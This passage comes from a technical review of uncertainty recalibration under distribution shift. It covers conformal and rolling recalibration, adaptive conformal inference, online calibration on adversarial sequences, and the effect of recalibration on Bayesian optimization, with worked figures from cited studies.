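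Recalibrating on data from one distribution can still help on another if the model errs in the same direction on both. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) estimated blood pressure from optical pulse sensors, calibrating on 45 patients from the training source and testing on four external datasets. They used an interval score in millimetres of mercury, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it, so lower is better. On short recordings from patients with cardiovascular disease, conformal recalibration improved the score for systolic pressure from 99.6 to 89.1 for an ensemble that predicts its own variance. After recalibration, the same ensemble scored 62.2 on the original source. But for ensembles trained only on squared error, some corrections became unstable on these recordings and made the score much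 worse. Moulaeifard and colleagues do not report coverage, so we can't tell how far it was from the nominal level.

Predictive intervals can lose coverage when the distribution of y given x changes, even if the test inputs overlap the training inputs, as in the air-quality data of Lawal and colleagues. They trained models on data from before December to convert a roadside sensor's signals into carbon monoxide concentrations, then applied them through the first winter. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of winter values lay outside the earlier range. On held-out hours from the earlier months, the 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the conformal boosted trees both had coverage between 93% and 97%, but from December to March monthly coverage was between 69% and 74% for the Gaussian process and between 86% and 93% for the boosted trees.

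The most reliable remedy is to calibrate on data from the new population. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) found the lowest miscalibration when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. *CrystalJev* (2026), which classifies materials by whether they are stable, found that 90% prediction sets calibrated on one database covered only 86% to 87% of cases in another. Calibrating on a random sample from the second database restored 90% coverage without retraining the model. The sample may not need to be large. For models of the forces between atoms, *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that the gains levelled off after about 25 atomic configurations, although each configuration supplies forces on many atoms.

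### Checks before using the map on new inputs

The first check is to hold out whole groups of data. If the data come from several sites, machines or laboratories, one trains and calibrates on all but one, measures coverage on the one left out, and repeats this for each. The lowest coverage matters more than the average. Coverage averaged 84% across the African stations but was only 65% in East Africa. If there are no natural groups, one can cluster the inputs and hold out each cluster in turn. This simulates extrapolation, but only over distances that occur within the existing data.

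Splitting clusters between training and calibration can lower coverage even without a shift. Lawal and colleagues showed this with forecasts of how long jet engines would last. When they set aside entire engines for calibration, the conformal Gaussian process covered 96% of outcomes on unseen engines. When they set aside random rows instead, so that most engines appeared in both training and calibration, coverage fell to 91% overall and 80% in the worst group. The model predicts more accurately for engines it was trained on, so the calibration errors were too small to represent its errors on new engines.

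The second check is to plot the recalibrated PIT values on held-out data against the distance to the nearest training input, measured in length-scales. For a Gaussian process, v(x)/a², which lies between 0 and 1, can be used instead of the distance. If the PIT values are uniform at every distance, a change in the typical distance will not harm calibration. If they spread towards 0 and 1 as the distance grows, the recalibration map will fail on more remote inputs. Plotting the PIT values against the predicted variance shows whether the model's wide and narrow intervals need different corrections. With 1,000 independent test points in five equal bins, the coverage of a 90% interval in each bin has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so only fairly large trends are visible.

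For spatial data, *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (Sen and Saha, 2026) offers a more formal diagnostic. It uses a Gaussian process covariance to remove the predictable part of the errors at neighbouring sites, and identifies regions where coverage is at risk if that covariance is wrong.

The third check measures overlap. The classifier used for the weights also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the calibration and new inputs. If it has equal numbers of each and classifies a share A of unseen cases correctly, the distance is at least 2A − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might still find a difference. Comparing one variable at a time, as Adjei and colleagues did, can miss changes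 in how the variables occur together. The user should also report the effective sample size and the share of new inputs that would get an infinite interval.

In a sparse Gaussian process, the size of the learned function can also indicate poor overlap between training and test inputs. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) describes a galaxy model in which this function returns to zero far from the inducing points. The function's typical size on one shifted sample was half its value on the training galaxies, while on unshifted samples it stayed within 3% of the training value.

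Where the source and new inputs overlap, the weights can also be used to estimate coverage on the new inputs before any new outcomes are available. The estimate is the weighted share of outcomes that fall inside their recalibrated intervals, computed on held-out source data not used to fit the map. Subtracting the unweighted share gives a direct estimate of the covariance between the weights and coverage. If the unweighted coverage is 90% and the weighted coverage is 84%, the new inputs fall more often where the intervals cover too little, and the map needs weights. The standard error depends on the effective sample size, and the estimate is valid only if the distribution of y given x is unchanged.

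Testing that last condition requires outcomes from the new population. A random sample of 50 is enough to reveal a large failure. If the 90% intervals are correct and the outcomes are independent, the chance that more than 10 of the 50 fall outside their intervals is only about 1%. If the true coverage is 65%, as in East Africa, the chance is about 98%.

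## Recalibration when data arrive in sequence or are chosen by the model

The previous section dealt with a single change, from a calibration population to a new one. In a time series the distribution can keep changing, and in Bayesian optimization the model picks the next input. Neither kind of data is exchangeable. However, outcomes keep arriving in both cases, so the correction can be updated as they arrive.

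### Rolling recalibration

The simplest approach is to fit Kuleshov's map to the latest W PIT values and refit it as outcomes come in. Wessel and Allen did this every week for electricity prices. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) also uses the distribution of past PIT values as the map. Each PIT value must come from a forecast made before the outcome was known. Graziani and colleagues therefore work from an archive of published forecasts and their outcomes.

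A short window gives a noisy map and a long one gives an outdated map. Suppose that the true map at level p drifts by δ per step and that the PIT values are independent. The values in the window are about W/2 steps old on average, so the mean squared error of the fitted map is roughly

p(1 − p)/W + δ²W²/4,

which is smallest at W = (2p(1 − p)/δ²)^(1/3). If coverage below the 90% quantile drifts by 5 percentage points in 100 days, the best window is about 90 days. The map then lags by 2.2 points and has a standard error of 3.2 points. A drift eight times slower allows a window four times as long, which halves both errors. In practice the drift is unknown and may be abrupt, and after a sudden change the window contains outdated values for another W steps.

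Tests also have to account for time order. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calibrates on the first 20% of each series' forecast windows and tests on the rest, except where a series has only one window. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) checks the PIT values for uniformity and uses their autocorrelations at lags one to four to check for independence. If a forecast is too low for months and then too high for months, its PIT values can be uniform overall but will be autocorrelated.

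### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of refitting a map, one can adjust the nominal level after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with conformal intervals and a target miss rate α, such as 0.1. At step t they use the interval with nominal miss rate α_t, observe the outcome, and set

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. Their experiments use a step size of γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

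| Step | α_t | Nominal level | Outcome | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90.00% | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 89.95% | miss | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 90.40% | miss | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 90.85% | hit | 0.0920 |

The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ Σ(α − err_t), and hence

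|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that this average over all test points replaces the usual guarantee for each point. Infinite intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would give exactly 90% coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also objects that correct long-run coverage does not rule out useless intervals. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that a fixed step size produces empty or all-inclusive sets infinitely often. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the level converges to the right value on independent data, but small steps react slowly to later changes.

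Coverage can also be poor at predictable times. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 on weekdays and 2 at weekends, and the model predicts the same distribution every day. With a small γ, the intervals stay near ±2.18. They cover 90% of outcomes overall, but 97% on weekdays and 72% at weekends. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) confirms that long-run calibration alone does not protect against undercoverage over shorter periods.

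The step size γ involves the same trade-off as the window length. In a simple case where the true miss rate rises one for one with α_t, an error in the miss rate is multiplied by 1 − γ at each step, on average. Even if the data distribution stays the same, the random updates give the miss rate a standard deviation of about √(γα(1 − α)/2).

| Step size γ | Steps to halve an error | Standard deviation with no drift | Bound on average error after 1,000 steps |
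|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 138 | 1.5 points | 18.1 points |
| 0.05 | 14 | 4.7 points | 1.9 points |

So the larger step has the better long-run guarantee and the less stable intervals.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the error at a single time, under stronger assumptions: a stationary changing environment, a fixed quantile function, and an algorithm that has run long enough to forget its starting value. Let α*_t be the nominal miss rate that would give exactly the target coverage at time t, and let L limit how steeply the true miss rate changes with the nominal one. The mean squared error of the miss rate is then at most

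L(1 + γ)/γ × E|α*_{t+1} − α*_t| + Lγ/2.

With L = 1, γ = 0.005 and no drift, this allows a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in the simple case. The first term grows with drift, and it grows faster when γ is small.

In their main experiment, Gibbs and Candès predict daily stock volatility with a model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. The non-adaptive method takes its quantiles from the scores of the same 1,250 days, so it is also a rolling correction with a long window. Its coverage over two-year periods strayed far from 90%, for example on Fannie Mae stock during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than would be expected if its misses were independent. Gibbs and Candès show four stocks on which the non-adaptive method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.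 The adaptive method's coverage also swung widely when they used a score that did not divide the errors by the predicted variance.

These results assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of τ steps by analysing τ interleaved sequences, each with its own updates. Each sequence has T/τ outcomes, so the bound grows about τ-fold. With a delay of seven steps and γ = 0.005, the bound is still 13 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

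### Online recalibration on arbitrary data

Adaptive conformal inference corrects coverage at one level and does not address accuracy. *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) dealt with binary outcomes and led to a method for whole distributions. Since the 1990s, forecasters have known how to stay calibrated on any sequence of zeros and ones, even if an opponent chooses it. Oakes's counterexample, in which the chance of rain depends on the announced forecast, does not apply because these methods draw each forecast at random and the opponent can't see the draw in advance.

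Such forecasts can be uninformative. For example, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, even though the forecast never indicates which outcome comes next. Kuleshov and Ermon therefore sort the probabilities from an existing classifier into buckets and run a separate calibration method in each bucket. The classifier's forecast is nearly constant within a bucket, and in the long run a calibrated forecaster does at least as well as any constant forecast. So the combined forecasts are calibrated and nearly as accurate as the classifier's.

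This holds only if accuracy is measured with a proper score. On the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, a calibrated forecaster with no other information predicts 1/3 each time and has an average absolute error of 0.44. Always predicting 0 is badly calibrated but has a lower error, 0.33.

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2025), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, extend the method to regression:

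1. Divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into N buckets, each with its own binary calibration method.
2. For any cutoff y, find the bucket that contains the base model's probability F_t(y), and use that bucket's current forecast as the corrected probability G_t(y).
3. After observing y_t, tell the method in bucket j whether F_t(y_t) ≤ j/N.

They state two guarantees for any stream, up to a tolerance ε. The first is calibration at every cutoff y, meaning that among the steps where G_t(y) = p, a share p of outcomes should be at most y. The second is low regret, meaning that the average CRPS of the corrected forecasts should exceed the base model's by at most ε in the long run. They assume that outcomes stay within a known range of length B, each binary method is calibrated on any sequence, and N is at least 2B/ε. The experiments use N = 20, so the regret bound allows average CRPS to increase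 by up to a tenth of the outcome range.

The proof has a gap, though, because it requires each binary method to be calibrated on the steps where a given cutoff falls in its bucket, while the algorithm trains the method on all steps. The earlier mix of correct forecasts with standard deviation 10 and forecasts with standard deviation 1 whose means are 1 too low shows the problem. If every predicted mean is 0 and the two kinds arrive in random order, the algorithm converges to Kuleshov's map. For the cutoff y = 1, the corrected probability is 36% for the first kind, where the true frequency is 54%, and 67% for the second, where it is 50%. The average CRPS rises from 3.24 to 3.48, and more buckets would not change this.

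Only calibration on average over the stream remains, which is an online counterpart of Kuleshov's result. Running Kuleshov and Ermon's method separately for each cutoff on a fine grid would restore both guarantees at those cutoffs, but it would need much more data, and the corrected probabilities might not increase with y.

Deshpande and colleagues tested the algorithm on four standard datasets, which they fed in batches to a Bayesian linear regression. The table gives the final calibration error, computed from the squared differences between the expected and observed shares of PIT values in each bin.

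| Dataset | Uncorrected | Kuleshov's method | Online recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to water fleas | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to minnows | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0031 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.332 | 0.286 | 0.116 |
| Facebook comments | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.052 |

Online recalibration had the lowest error in all four cases. A version without random draws did worse in each, so randomisation seems to help even when no opponent chooses the data.

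### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the minimum of a function f that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as a neural network's test error as a function of its training settings. A Gaussian process fitted to the evaluations so far predicts f at every candidate input, and an acquisition function combines the predicted mean m(x) and uncertainty s(x) to choose the next input. The lower confidence bound rule picks the input with the smallest m(x) − κs(x), so a larger κ means more exploration. Expected improvement picks the input with the largest average gain over the best value found. Forecasts also guided decisions in the 2018 inventory task, but in Bayesian optimization the decisions determine which data the model is fitted to next.

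The chosen inputs therefore differ systematically from earlier ones. Later evaluations tend to cluster around the best point found, and exploration favours inputs with large predicted uncertainty, including those where the model exaggerates it. The model can then look too cautious from the PIT values at chosen inputs, even if it is overconfident in regions the search never visits. Weighting can't fix this, because those regions contain no calibration points. A run may also have only 25 evaluations. Even if these were independent, the observed frequency at the 90% level would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

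Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, apply an update like that of Gibbs and Candès at every quantile level. They prove that the observed frequency at each level is within (1 + η)/(ηT) of its target after T steps, where η is the step size. This bound is loose in short runs. With η = 0.1 and T = 25, it is 44 percentage points. Raising η lowers the bound towards 1/T, but the corrected quantiles then jump between minus and plus infinity. In practice the method depends on a different step, fitting the recalibration map to leave-one-out PIT values.

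On the one-input Forrester function, the search started from three points that missed the region of the global minimum. With the ordinary Gaussian process, which was overconfident, the search stayed near a local minimum. The recalibrated process widened its intervals after 12 steps, and the search found the right region. The table gives the average minimum found on three test functions (lower is better).

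| Function (inputs) | Uncorrected | Recalibrated | Runs in which recalibration did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester (1) | −0.99 | −4.98 | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley (2) | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Alpine (10) | 15.5 | 12.5 | 3 of 5 |

If the two methods were equally good, recalibration would win at least four of five runs 19% of the time. On seven further comparisons it won 23 of 35 runs, and it would win at least that many by chance about 5% of the time. It did worse on a function with many sharp edges. In tests on tuning an image classifier, recalibration found a lower average error on the CIFAR-10 dataset in about half as many steps, but it did not help on SVHN.

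### Does better calibration find better optima?

Foldager and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, with 1,000 runs for each type of model. They used ten test problems in each dimension from 1 to 10 and ten random starts per problem. Each run began with 10 random points and added 90 more chosen by expected improvement. They measured calibration on 1,000 independent test points, and performance by regret, the gap between the true minimum and the function value at the best point found.

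| Model | Calibration error, before | After | Final regret, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.561 | 0.586 |

Recalibration improved every model's calibration but did not noticeably lower any model's final regret. For the Gaussian process, the total regret over all steps rose from 6.8 to 8.9 (standard errors 0.5 and 0.9), so the recalibrated search may have been slower.

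Models with lower calibration error tended to have lower regret, with a correlation of 0.28 across all models but only 0.02 among runs with a Gaussian process. The overall correlation therefore arises because some types of model are both better calibrated and better at optimization. It does not show that improving one model's calibration helps.

Foldager and colleagues also multiplied the predicted standard deviations by constants between 0.01 and 100. Moderate changes did little harm, but regret rose quickly once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. At the same calibration error, overconfident models did better than overcautious ones, probably because expected improvement behaves more and more like random search as the predicted uncertainty grows.

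These results conflict with those of Deshpande and colleagues on whether recalibrating a Gaussian process speeds up the search. The number of starting points may explain much of the difference, since the benefit shrank as that number grew in the 2024 paper's tests on the Forrester function. The table gives the area under the curve of the best value found so far, which is lower for a faster search.

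| Starting points | Uncorrected | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.083 |

Foldager and colleagues always started with ten points. With only three, a search guided by a Gaussian process is more likely to get stuck at a local minimum, and wider intervals can help it escape. The 2025 online method started with three points, and on the two-input Six-Hump Camel function it lowered the average minimum found from −0.38 to −1.03. Chance may also account for some of the positive results, since they come from five runs per task.

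The studies also use different acquisition functions, which determine what a correction can change. With the lower confidence bound rule, recalibration changes only the multiple of s(x) in each quantile, so it is equivalent to choosing a new κ from the data. Foldager and colleagues suggest that tuning the amount of exploration directly might work better. Deshpande and colleagues compared recalibration with a method that adapts the confidence bound during the search, and recalibration did better on two tasks and about equally well on a third. This is some evidence that the leave-one-out errors contain useful information about how much to explore, at least in short runs from a poor start.

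### Recent work on design and control

Newer results have not settled the dispute. Ong (2026), in *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration*, divides the data among local Gaussian processes and combines their predictions, which tends to overestimate the variance. To correct this, Ong multiplies each local function variance v(x) by about (1 + v(x)/σ²)^(−0.32), where σ² is the noise variance. This reduces v(x) by 20% when it equals σ². On 47 test functions with 2 to 15 inputs, the correction lowered average regret, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 1.4%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The formula uses no observed errors, so the experiment tests the effect of smaller variances rather than a correction fitted to outcomes.

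The form of the corrected distribution also matters in sequential design. A conformal predictive system can leave some probability on an unbounded range below the smallest threshold, and the expected improvement then has no finite value. For sequential design, Pion and Vazquez recommend the smooth distributions of BCR-GP, which avoid this problem.

If the system changes during the search, the calibration data must also be recent. *Stay or Switch* (2026) uses Bayesian optimization to choose the active ports of a reconfigurable antenna while the radio environment drifts. The method keeps a buffer of the last W conformal scores, rescales the model's uncertainty by their quantile, and weighs the expected gain from switching ports against the energy that switching uses. The buffer has the same trade-off as any rolling window. An added difficulty is that the controller's choices determine which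 scores enter it.
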